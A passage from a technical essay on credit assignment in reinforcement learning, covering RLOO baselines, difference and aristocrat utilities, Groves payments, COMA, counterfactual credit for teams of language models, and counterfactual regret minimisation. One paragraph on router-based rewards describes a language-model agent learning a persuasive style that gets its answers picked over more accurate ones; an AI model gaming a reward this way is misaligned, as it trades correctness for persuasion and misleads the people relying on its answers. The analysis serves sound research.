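If three samples earn 10, 8 and 1, their signals are 5.5, 2.5 and −8. Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed using the average of the other samples as the baseline in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (2019). Their slides for a later paper, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020), credit the formula to Mnih and Rezende (2016). The proof applies because the agent draws each answer separately. The derivation in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) requires only that the baseline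 be independent of the answer it is compared with. The baseline averages to the state value over many groups, but it can be far from that value in any one group. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that for a question the model gets right half the time, the baseline's standard error is 0.19 with eight answers and 0.13 with sixteen.

The method, usually called RLOO, is now common in training language models, and *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it one of the most popular ways to estimate advantages for them. Papers that use it often cite *Back to Basics* (2024). RLOO saves a lot of memory because it needs no value network, which in earlier systems was typically a copy of the language model. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) mentions this saving in its work on models that write code. *Long-MDR* (2026) uses RLOO to train an agent that does research over many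 rounds of tool use, and gives every action in an attempt the same signal. *Long-MDR* does not divide by the spread of the group's rewards, a step that can change the objective. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) applies RLOO to mathematical problems but adds a small entropy bonus and a small KL penalty to the loss. The proof covers the leave-one-out average but not those two terms.

A baseline can still depend on an output that has been left out of the average. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) trains a language model so that the features of its outputs match those of reference texts, and part of each output's reward depends on how similar it is to the other outputs in the group. The others' rewards therefore depend on the output left out. To remove this dependence, the method recomputes that part of the others' rewards without the omitted output before averaging.

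A baseline can also use information that the agent never receives. In a Sudoku task, Venkatraman and colleagues gave the value network the completed grid but gave the language model only the puzzle. The solution is fixed before the model writes anything, so using it to predict the reward does not bias the update. In another task, the value network received the other answers in the group and their rewards. Across four experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, these baselines led to higher rewards than an ordinary value network and, where there was a group, than the group average. The network's input must not include the reward for the answer being evaluated or the later words of that answer, because the word the model is choosing can affect both.

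Venkatraman and colleagues contrast this with self-distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that sees the extra information. That information then becomes part of the target, and the best policy under the new objective can differ from the best policy under the reward alone.

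## Several agents: counterfactual baselines and difference rewards

When agents on a team all receive the same payoff, that payoff does not show what any one agent contributed. An agent may choose well while its teammates do badly, and training may then make its good choice less likely. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem. Training every agent on the shared payoff still pushes each in the right direction on average, but the noise grows with the size of the team.

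Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines reduce the noise by subtracting an estimate of what the team would have received if one agent had acted differently. The estimate depends on the teammates but not on that agent's action, so the agent still ranks its actions by the team's payoff. The ranking can change if the agent's action affects the subtracted amount, for example because teammates react to it.

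### Difference rewards

Let G(a, b) be the team's payoff when the agent takes action a and its teammates take actions b. The agent's *difference reward* is

D(a) = G(a, b) − G(c, b),

where c is a fixed default action, such as doing nothing. The second term does not contain a, so it cancels when two actions are compared.

Suppose that, given what the partner is doing, the team gets 5 if the agent takes action X and 3 if it takes Y. If the default action would give 4, the difference rewards are +1 and −1. If it would give 0, they are 5 and 3, but the gap between them is still 2.

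Now suppose the partner sometimes does something that adds 20 to every outcome, including the default's. The shared payoff is then sometimes 23 for the worse action and sometimes 5 for the better one. With the first default, the difference rewards are still +1 and −1. The choice of default affects how much noise the subtraction removes. If the default would leave the team with nothing no matter what the partner did, the difference reward would equal the team's payoff and be just as noisy.

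### Wonderful life and aristocrat utilities

Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* summarises much of the theory, which comes from two researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center. The paper distinguishes the "world utility", the team's payoff, from the "private utility" that each agent learns to maximise. Its alignment condition is that the system be *factored*, meaning that each agent's private utility ranks its moves exactly as the world utility does when the other agents' moves are held fixed.

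Giving every agent the team's payoff satisfies this condition, but makes learning hard because everyone else's moves affect the payoff too. Tumer and Wolpert therefore also measure a utility's *learnability*, which is roughly how strongly it responds to the agent's own move compared with the moves of others. Two of their utilities score better on this measure and are still factored:

- The **wonderful life utility** is the difference reward defined above. It is factored whichever default action the designer picks.
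- The **aristocrat utility** subtracts the average payoff over the agent's possible moves, with the other agents' moves held fixed.

In the example, an agent that takes X and Y equally often has an average payoff of 4, so its aristocrat utilities are +1 and −1. As with an advantage, adding another action would change both scores but not the gap between them.

Tumer and Wolpert tested these utilities on the problem of choosing a subset of faulty measuring devices whose errors cancel out. Each device had its own agent, which decided whether to include it. With 100 devices, agents trained on the shared payoff had difficulty learning, and agents trained on the aristocrat utility did best. A simple search, which tried random changes and kept those that helped, performed between the two. With 1,000 devices, the aristocrat utility outperformed the search by a factor of twenty.

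A factored system can still settle on a suboptimal outcome, because the condition covers only one agent's move at a time. Suppose a team of two agents receives a reward of 10 if both choose X, 8 if both choose Y, and 0 otherwise. When both choose Y, either agent would reduce the team's reward from 8 to 0 by switching alone, and subtracting the reward for a default action does not change that.

### The Groves payment rule

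Economists use the same subtraction to encourage honest bidding. Under a rule named after Theodore Groves, participants report what each possible outcome is worth to them, and the organiser picks the outcome with the highest total. The organiser then pays each participant the total value that the others reported for that outcome, minus an amount h that depends only on the others' reports. A participant ends up with

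own value + others' reported value − h.

The first two terms add up to the quantity the organiser maximises when the participant reports honestly. The participant cannot affect h, so lying cannot help.

For a single item, a common choice of h is the highest total the others could have reached without this participant, which gives a second-price auction. If three bidders value the item at 10, 8 and 1, the first wins and pays 8, for a net gain of 2. If she understates her value as 7, she loses the item and gains nothing. With h = 0, she would end up with 10 if she reported honestly and a payment of 8 if she understated. Under either rule, honesty leaves her 2 better off than understating, although the organiser's costs are very different.

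Bidders start with conflicting interests, and paying each bidder the others' values aligns those interests. Agents in a team already share a payoff, so they need the subtraction only to reduce noise. Like the alignment condition for teams, the Groves guarantee covers one participant at a time. If the second bidder reported 1 instead of 8, the winner would pay 1 instead of 8, so the two could profit by agreeing on this beforehand.

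### The COMA baseline

Computing a difference reward usually requires a simulator and a sensible default action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided both with a method known as COMA. It trains a central network, the *critic*, to estimate Q(s, u), the team's expected return when the agents take the joint action u in state s. The advantage for agent i is

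Aᵢ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − b(s, u₋ᵢ),  
b(s, u₋ᵢ) = Σ πᵢ(u′ᵢ | τᵢ) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′ᵢ)).

Here u₋ᵢ is the teammates' actions and τᵢ is agent i's history of observations and actions. The sum covers every action agent i could have taken, so the baseline is the team's average return if agent i drew its action again while its teammates' actions stayed the same. Subtracting this baseline gives an aristocrat utility that uses the expected return instead of the immediate payoff.

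The baseline adds no bias, for the same reason as with a single agent. Once the state, the histories and the teammates' actions are fixed, b is constant and only agent i's action is random, so the baseline's average contribution to the update is zero. This requires the agents to draw their actions independently given their histories. If a teammate saw agent i's action before choosing its own, its choice would depend on uᵢ, and holding that choice fixed would change the probabilities of agent i's actions.

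Without the baseline, the average update is the sum over agents of Q(s, u) ∇log πᵢ. The team's joint policy π is the product of the agents' policies, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs, and the update equals Q(s, u) ∇log π(u | s). COMA therefore follows the same gradient on average as a method that treats the team as one agent maximising the shared return.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves a more general version. A baseline is harmless if, given what happened before the agent acted, its average value does not depend on the agent's action. The baseline can therefore be random, like the payoff from a separate run without the agent.

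### COMA in StarCraft

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with one agent controlling each unit. Agents could see only as far as their weapons could reach. They all received the same reward, which was the damage the team inflicted minus half the damage it took, plus bonuses for kills and for winning.

One comparison method also used a central critic but subtracted the state value V(s) instead of the counterfactual baseline. In another, each agent learned independently with its own critic. The table gives each method's average win rate over 35 training runs, using the better of two variants for independent learning. It also gives win rates for a hand-written rule under which units advance and attack one enemy at a time.

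| Battle | Independent learning | Central critic, V(s) subtracted | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% | 35% |
| 5 marines | 63% | 71% | 81% | 66% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27% | 39% | 47% | 63% |

Neither baseline changes the average gradient when the critic is exact, so COMA leads the V(s) method because it learns the same objective better. The lead is clear only in the battle with five wraiths, because the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap in the other three. In the last battle, the hand-written rule won more often than any learned method did on average.

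### Counterfactual credit among language models

Recent work also uses counterfactual credit to train teams of language models. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is the reward for the team's answer minus the reward for the Solver's answer when it works alone. The solo answer does not depend on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting its reward adds no bias.

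This credit raised accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward, across four base models. On a smaller test of competition problems, it raised one model's accuracy from 42.5% to 52.5% and lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. Li and colleagues report single runs, and their method used more computation than the shared reward, so these results are weak evidence that the method trains better teams.

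Their no-bias theorem covers the plain difference, but the implementation also standardises it and passes it through tanh, a function that flattens large values. When answers are simply right or wrong, tanh keeps the order of two messages for the same question, because a message's average score rises linearly with its chance of leading to a right answer. With graded rewards, the order could change. Suppose the differences have a running mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. A message that always adds 0.25 scores 0.76 after tanh. A message that adds 1 four times in ten, and otherwise nothing, scores 0.40 on average, even though it adds more on average.

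In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimate each message's credit by running the alternatives. Their method, C3, returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, replaces the message with another sample from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish. It then compares the average reward after each message with the average for the alternatives. C3 can restart from that point because the agents communicate only through recorded text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists C3 as the only method it reviews that estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages, and notes that the computation required grows with the number of messages.

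In a two-agent team trained with five random seeds, C3 reached 82.8% on the same 500 problems. A method that gives every message in a run the same score reached 74.5%, and one with a learned critic reached 69.3%. On easier school-level problems, C3 and the shared-score method both reached 93.4%.

Chen and colleagues also analysed removing an agent, which is what Li and colleagues do. Deleting a message changes what later agents read, which shifts the credit of every alternative at that point by the same amount, so the ranking of the Thinker's possible messages stays the same. But the shift differs between points in the conversation, so we cannot tell from these credits whether the Thinker or the Solver contributed more.

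### Dividing the reward among agents

Some credit rules give each agent a share of the team's reward, and the rest of the reward can depend on what the agent does. Ben-Gal and Tong analyse systems in which several language models propose answers and a router picks one. If only the agent whose answer is picked receives the reward, each agent learns to maximise its own reward from being picked. This is the team's reward minus the reward that goes to its competitors, and an agent can reduce the subtracted term by getting picked more often.

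For example, suppose an agent can write in a persuasive style, which gets its answer picked 80% of the time and is right 50% of the time, or in a careful style, which gets picked 40% of the time and is right 60% of the time. Its only competitor is right 90% of the time. The persuasive style earns the agent 0.40 on average and the careful style earns it 0.24. But the team is right 58% of the time with the persuasive style and 78% with the careful one.

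The *Shapley value*, a standard way of dividing a group's payoff, can also reverse a ranking. It averages an agent's contribution across every order in which the group could have formed. Suppose a partner completes a task worth 5, and the agent can either duplicate that task or complete another worth 2. Duplicating adds 5 if the agent joins first and 0 if it joins second, for an average of 2.5. The other task always adds 2. Training on the Shapley value would favour the duplicate, which leaves the team with 5 instead of 7. Ben-Gal and Tong show that when credit is calculated by removing agents, only the comparison between the full team and the team without this one agent is guaranteed to be a valid signal.

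In their experiment, nine agents answering mathematics questions learned faster with a valid removal-based signal than with the shared reward. With three agents, there was no clear difference.

### When the action changes the counterfactual

Difference rewards hold the teammates' actions fixed, which is a mistake if the teammates were responding to the agent. Suppose the agent moves first and its partner responds, and the team earns 5 after X and 3 after Y. The partner's response to X would have earned the team 4 even if the agent had taken the default action, but its response to Y would have earned nothing. Holding the responses fixed gives X a score of 5 − 4 = 1 and Y a score of 3 − 0 = 3, so the agent learns to choose Y because it gets no credit for prompting the better response.

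The remedy is to let the partner choose a new response in the counterfactual. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends the aristocrat utility to teams that act in a fixed order. Its baseline is the team's expected reward given only the actions taken before the agent's turn, averaged over what the agent might do and how later agents would respond. In the example, an agent that chooses X and Y equally often gets a baseline of 4 and scores of +1 and −1, which restores the right order. C3 also lets later agents choose new responses.

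More generally, using events that happen after an action to predict the payoff can introduce bias. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use such events in their baselines to separate skill from luck. To avoid this bias, they constrain the information they extract from the events so that it does not reveal the agent's action.

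The state can cause the same problem when a task has several steps. Suppose an agent can first build a machine or wait. With the machine, the team earns 10 at the next step whatever the agent does. Without the machine, the team earns 2 if the agent works and 0 if it does nothing, which is the default. Building is therefore better for the team. But if the agent's reward at each step is the team's payoff minus what the default would have given in the same state, its reward is 10 − 10 = 0 after building and 2 − 0 = 2 after waiting and then working. The agent learns not to build, because the machine also raises the default payoff that is subtracted.

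COMA avoids this problem because its baseline affects only the update for the current action, not the return credited to earlier actions. A designer who wants to keep a difference reward can apply the default to everything the agent's choices affect, including later states. In the example, the reward would then compare the actual history with one in which nobody built the machine. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* calls this the "effect set" version of the wonderful life utility, and states that it is factored whatever the system's dynamics. This version requires knowing what the agent's choices affect, which is often difficult.

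### When the model of the payoff is wrong

In COMA, the learned critic estimates both terms of the advantage, the value of the action taken and the baseline subtracted from it. Errors in the baseline don't change the average update, but errors in the action values can. If the critic estimates 3.5 for an action worth 5 and 4 for an action worth 3, training favours the worse action. Replacing the estimated action value with the team's observed return would avoid this bias but make the updates noisier.

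Critics can be quite inaccurate. Chen and colleagues compared rankings of alternative messages with a reference based on 16 fresh runs of each message. C3's rankings, based on four runs of each message, correlated with the reference at 0.69, while those of a critic trained on the same data correlated at 0.29. Two such references correlated with each other at 0.73. COMA's baseline also requires estimates for actions the agent did not take. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) points out that these estimates are accurate only if the agent has tried each action often enough in that state, which becomes less likely as its policy settles on a few actions.

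A simpler model needs less data but may not be able to represent the payoff. Deshmukh and colleagues fit a model in which the team's reward is the sum of a separate contribution from each agent. In a simulated team of 16, the mean squared error of the resulting credits was 30 times lower than that of a signal shared by all agents. But suppose two agents earn 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. When both choose at random, each action is worth the same on average, so the additive model gives the second agent no credit for choosing differently from the first. Deshmukh and colleagues handle this kind of game by adding terms for pairs of agents.

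## Counterfactual regret minimisation: learning from regret without valuing it

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) computes strategies for games with hidden information, such as poker. A program plays against itself many times. At each decision, it calculates how much better each action would have done than its current strategy, adds up these regrets over the rounds, and gives higher probabilities to the actions with larger totals. The regrets change only these probabilities. The rules of the game still set the payoffs, so a poker program that learns this way still plays to win chips.

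### Regret matching

At every decision, CFR applies a simpler rule called *regret matching*. In a repeated game, a player's cumulative regret for action a after T rounds is

R(a) = Σ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where aₜ and bₜ are what the player and the opponent did in round t, and u is the player's payoff. In the next round the player takes each action with probability proportional to its positive regret:

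P(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(a′), 0).

Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and has just played rock and lost to paper. Rock has a regret of 0. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the player also has an option that always scores −2, or a second copy of scissors.

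| Option | Payoff against paper | Regret | Next probability | With the −2 option | With scissors duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Scissors | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 for both copies |
| Always −2 | −2 | −1 | not on the menu | 0 | not on the menu |

Adding the −2 option doesn't change the probabilities, because its regret is negative and the rule treats negative regret as zero. Adding a second copy of scissors, which also has a regret of 2, raises the combined probability of scissors from 2/3 to 4/5. The odds of paper against either copy are still 1:2, so this is the red bus/blue bus problem again.

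The duplicate changes the learning path but not the payoffs or the *Nash equilibrium*, the pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In equilibrium the player still chooses scissors a third of the time, split in any way between the two copies. Later rounds correct an excess of scissors. If the player now draws scissors from the original menu and loses to rock, the totals become 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, and paper becomes the most likely choice.

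In some versions of the rule, adding an option whose payoff is always −2 can change how the player chooses among the other options. CFR compares each action's payoff with the expected payoff of the player's current mix, not with the payoff of the action drawn. If the player starts by mixing rock, paper and scissors equally and the opponent plays paper, the mix averages 0, the regrets are −1, 0 and 1, and the player is certain to choose scissors next. If the equal mix also includes the −2 option, the average falls to −0.5, the regrets for paper and scissors rise to 0.5 and 1.5, and the player next chooses paper a quarter of the time.

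In both versions, the subtraction preserves the differences between actions, as subtracting a baseline does. The extra option can change the action probabilities only because the rule sets negative totals to zero.

### From one choice to a whole game

In poker, a player makes several decisions without seeing the opponent's cards. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) shows how to apply regret matching to each decision separately. Each decision corresponds to an *information set*, a group of situations that look the same to the player who has to act. An example is "I hold the queen and my opponent has bet", which covers every card the opponent might have.

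The *counterfactual value* of action a at information set I is

v(I, a) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) · u(h, a).

The sum runs over the situations h in the information set I. The weight π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead to h, and u(h, a) is the player's expected payoff from taking a there and following the current strategy afterwards. The weight leaves out the probability of the player's own earlier choices, as though the player had been trying to reach I, so the algorithm can learn about situations that the current strategy avoids.

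The regret for one round is the action's value minus the average value of the current mix σ:

r(I, a) = v(I, a) − Σ σ(I, a′) v(I, a′).

Kuhn poker is a two-player game with three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. Player 1 may check or bet a chip, and if player 1 bets, player 2 may fold or call. Suppose both players start with uniform strategies, player 2 holds the queen, and player 1 bets. Player 1 has either the jack or the king. Each of these deals has probability 1/6 and player 1 bets half the time, so each situation has weight 1/12. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, so its counterfactual value is 0. Folding loses one chip either way, so its value is −1/6. The even mix of the two is worth −1/12, so the regret is +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, and on the next iteration player 2 always calls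 a bet with the queen.

The full algorithm is:

1. Set all regret totals to zero and give every action at an information set the same probability.
2. Compute the counterfactual value of every action at every information set under the current strategies.
3. Subtract the value of the current mix and add the result to the action's running total.
4. Set the next strategy at each information set by regret matching on the totals.
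5. Add the current strategy to a running average, weighted by the probability that the player's own choices lead to the information set.
6. Repeat from step 2, and at the end return the average strategy.

In step 2, the value of an early action is the expected number of chips at the end of the hand. This value doesn't include regret from later decisions, so an early action gets no extra value for leading to decisions with little regret.

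### Why low regret leads to equilibrium

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. Reducing each of those is therefore enough, and regret matching guarantees that after T rounds

average regret ≤ Δ · |I| · √|A| / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs, |I| is the number of information sets, and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them.

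In rock-paper-scissors, Δ is 2 and there is one information set with three actions, so 120,000 rounds guarantee an average regret of at most 0.01. Duplicating scissors raises the number of rounds needed to 160,000. Adding the −2 option instead raises it to 360,000, because that option also widens the range of payoffs. These are worst-case figures, but *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) notes that CFR often converges faster in practice. Useless options can still slow learning without changing what the player is learning to do.

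The link to equilibrium holds in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players' average regret is at most ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, in which neither can gain more than 2ε by switching. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) gives a short proof of a more general result. In the zero-sum case, the proof starts with player 1 averaging v per round and player 2 averaging −v. Player 1's regret is at most ε, so no strategy earns player 1 more than v + ε against player 2's average strategy. Likewise, no strategy earns player 2 more than −v + ε against player 1's average strategy, so player 1's average strategy earns at least v − ε against any opponent. Player 1 can therefore gain at most 2ε by switching, and the same reasoning applies to player 2.

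The theorem applies to average strategies. The current strategies may keep cycling from mostly scissors to mostly paper to mostly rock, while their average settles at one third for each move.

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, show that regret matching comes to favour actions that do almost as well as possible by the ordinary payoffs. An action has positive regret if it would have earned more, on average, than the player received. If the largest average regret is ε, the best fixed action would have earned at most ε more than the player received. Every action with positive regret therefore has a payoff within ε of the best reply's payoff against the opponent's average play. The rule picks from these actions, so its choices get closer to the best possible payoff as ε shrinks.

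### Counterfactual regret and advantage

The regret formula has the same form as an advantage. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018), in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*, worked out the exact relation:

advantage(I, a) = r(I, a) / B(I),

where B(I) is the probability that chance and the opponents' choices lead to the information set. An ordinary action value assumes that the player has already arrived at I, so by Bayes' rule it divides the weights by their total. The player's own earlier choices contribute the same factor to every situation in the set, because players remember what they did, and that factor cancels. In the Kuhn poker example, calling is worth 0 and folding −1 once player 1 has bet, so the advantages are +1/2 and −1/2. B(I) is 1/6, which gives back the regrets of +1/12 and −1/12.

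B(I) is the same for every action at an information set, so regrets and advantages rank the actions identically within a round. Their totals over several rounds can rank the actions differently, because B(I) changes with the opponent's strategy. Suppose calling is 1 better than folding in a round where the opponent bets with probability 0.9, and 3 worse in a round where the opponent bets with probability 0.1. Calling is then ahead by 0.6 in total regret, which is weighted by B(I), but folding is ahead by 2 in total advantage, which is unweighted. The weighted total matches the payoffs, since the player faces the first situation nine times as often.

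Srinivasan and colleagues also tried applying the cut at zero to policy gradients, by weighting updates with only the positive part of each advantage. In Leduc poker, a small game with two rounds of betting, this variant seemed to stop improving earlier than the variant that used plain advantages. Their theory doesn't guarantee an equilibrium for any of the variants, because the bounds on total regret include a term that can grow as fast as the number of learning rounds.

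### Results in poker

Zinkevich and colleagues applied CFR to two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states. They grouped similar hands to reduce it to 1.65 × 10¹² states, still a hundred times more than any version earlier methods had solved. After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, a worst-case opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the resulting strategy. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. The 2.2 figure applies only to the reduced game, and an opponent who distinguished between the grouped hands might have won more.

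*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that CFR keeps negative regret totals but ignores them when setting probabilities, whereas a later version, CFR+, resets them to zero after every round. If an action has a regret of −4 and then +3, its CFR total is −1 and it gets no probability. Its CFR+ total is 3, so it can be played in the next round. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits CFR+ with enabling the program Cepheus to solve two-player limit hold'em. Two of CFR's successors, Libratus and DeepStack, later beat professionals at no-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet.

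Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) questioned whether neural networks need CFR to learn such games. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, they compared seven algorithms in about 7,000 training runs on five games, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. They computed exactly how much a worst-case opponent could win from each trained strategy. The specialised methods, including one based on CFR, did no better than general policy-gradient methods such as PPO. The comparison included only one CFR-based method and left out the original form of CFR, which stores a separate total for every action and which Rudolph and colleagues describe as the gold standard for games small enough to allow that. But the result fits the relation between regret and advantage, since both kinds of method learn from versions of the same comparison.

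Researchers have also automated the design of regret formulas. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites the code for CFR, and a search keeps versions whose strategies lose less to a worst-case opponent. The search allows any change to how the algorithm accumulates regret, because the score depends only on the payoffs of the finished strategies.

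### Outside two-player zero-sum games

With more than two players, or with payoffs that don't sum to zero, low regret guarantees only that the history of play approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. These are probability distributions over joint actions in which no player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others carried on as before.

Such a distribution can include actions that are never sensible. An action is *strictly dominated* if some alternative pays more whatever the other players do. Gibson gives an example in which the column player always receives 0 and the row player receives:

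| Row's action | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

Bottom's payoff is always 1 lower than Middle's. Suppose play is (Top, a) half the time, (Middle, b) a quarter of the time and (Bottom, b) a quarter of the time. The row player averages 1.25. Always playing Top would have averaged 0.5, Middle 1 and Bottom 0, so the row player has no regret despite playing a dominated action a quarter of the time. Regret compares the whole history with a single fixed action. Here the row player gains from matching the column player's moves, which no fixed action can do, and this gain is larger than the loss from playing Bottom.

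Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of dominated actions. In their example, two players earn 1 each if they both choose the same action out of two, and each action has a copy that works the same way but earns its user slightly less. Suppose the reduction is 0.1 and both players always use the copies, switching together so that they use each equally often. They then average 0.9, while any fixed action would earn at most 0.5 on average, so neither player has any regret.

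These examples show what low regret permits, but regret matching gives a stronger guarantee. In Gibson's game, Bottom's total regret falls another 1 behind Middle's every round. Middle's average regret cannot stay above zero in the long run, so Bottom's total eventually becomes negative and the player stops choosing it. Gibson proves that regret matching eliminates strictly dominated actions in this way, along with actions that become dominated once others are removed. For CFR, his proof also requires that the opponents keep reaching the information set often enough, and that rounds in which some information set has no action with positive regret become rare. He checked the second condition by experiment but could not prove it in general.

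The average strategy can be misleading in these games. Suppose two players alternate between (Left, left) and (Right, right), which pay the first player 3, while a mismatch pays 0. The first player can also choose Safe, which always pays 2. The first player averages 3 and has no regret. But an average strategy that picks Left or Right at random matches the other player only half the time, so it earns 1.5, less than Safe. Gibson therefore suggests using the current strategy instead of the average when there are more than two players, which also halves the memory CFR needs. A program he built with CFR won the three-player events of the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition, although no theorem guarantees that CFR finds an equilibrium in three-player games.

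### When an extra option changes the equilibrium

Adding an option to a game can change how a player chooses among the old ones, because the other players respond to it. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option a third of the time. Some people add a fourth option, the well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. In equilibrium both players then choose paper, scissors and the well a third of the time each and never choose rock. Rock still gets the same result against each of the old options, but it is now a worse choice because opponents also play the well.

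The new option is worth playing in that game, but when a game has several equilibria, even an option that nobody keeps using can decide which one the players reach. The earlier team game, for example, gives a reward of 10 if both agents choose X, 8 if both choose Y, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agents start by choosing at random and update by regret matching against their current mix. X averages 5 and Y averages 4, so only X has positive regret, and both agents choose X from then on.

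Now suppose both agents have a third option, Z, which always gives its user −1. If one agent chooses Z, the other earns 8 from Y and 0 from X. X and Y both strictly dominate Z. But when both agents start by choosing at random among the three, X averages 3.3 and Y averages 5.3. After one update, each agent chooses Y 78% of the time and X 22%, and neither chooses Z again. After the next update, both choose Y and stay there, each earning 8 instead of 10.

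An observer would see one of these agents settle on X from {X, Y} but on Y from {X, Y, Z}, which violates condition α. The agent's payoffs are the same on both menus, with 10 when both agents choose X and 8 when both choose Y. On either menu, X is the better reply to a partner who plays X, and Y to a partner who plays Y. As with Sen's invitation to tea, the violation disappears once the description of an option includes the circumstances that matter to the agent, here what the partner plays.

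That explanation also predicts what the agent will do with a different partner, which is a better reason to accept it than the fact that it removes the violation. Suppose that after 100 rounds on the larger menu, a partner who always plays X replaces the original one. X then gains 10 in regret each round, and after about 80 rounds the agent starts choosing it. With the CFR+ rule, which doesn't store negative totals, the agent chooses X 73% of the time after a single round. If Z's presence had made the agent prefer Y to X for its own sake, the agent would not return to X with the new partner while Z was still available. The test requires the agent to keep learning, because a frozen policy would keep playing Y with any partner.

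This kind of dependence cannot lower a player's payoff in a two-player zero-sum game, because every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff. In other games it can, as it does for the agents who end up with 8. A designer could prevent that by removing Z or starting both agents closer to X, without changing what either agent earns from any outcome. An agent that ranked its options by worst-case regret would be different, because its objective would depend on which options were available.

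## When the same subtraction is moved into the reward

Subtracting a room's average payoff from the reward can change the agent's preferences, because the reward also counts towards the earlier choice of room, and that choice determines which average is subtracted. The subtraction changes no preference when the average serves only as a baseline.

### Two rooms

Suppose an agent must again choose between two doors, but the left room now offers payoffs of 10 and 2 and the right room offers 5 and 1. The task ends once the agent takes a payoff, and the reward is the payoff minus the room's plain average. The averages are 6 and 3, so the most the agent can earn is 4 on the left and 2 on the right. It goes left, as an agent maximising the payoff would.

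If the left room's lower payoff rises from 2 to 10, the average there becomes 10 and both options give a reward of 0. The right room still offers a reward of 2, so the agent goes right and takes a payoff of 5 when it could have had 10. Adding a bad option makes a room more attractive. With the original payoffs, adding an option worth −12 to the right room lowers the average there to −2. Taking the 5 then gives a reward of 7, so the agent goes right, although it will never take the −12.

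An agent that uses the averages only as baselines goes left in all three cases. If b is the baseline at the doors, and the second method uses no further baseline in the room, the learning signals are:

| Use of the room average | Signal for the choice of door | Signal for the choice in the room |
|---|---|---|
| As a baseline | payoff − b | payoff − room average |
| Subtracted from the reward | payoff − room average − b | payoff − room average |

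Inside the room, moving the subtraction into the reward leaves the learning signal unchanged. When the agent chooses a door, however, the room average depends on its choice, so the average acts like an uncorrected action-dependent baseline.

### Potential-based shaping

The subtraction doesn't change what the agent prefers if the agent also receives the room's average on entering. Going left and taking the 10 then earns 6 + 4 = 10, and going right and taking the 5 earns 3 + 2 = 5. If the 2 in the left room rises to 10, going left and taking the original 10 earns 10 + 0, which is still 10.

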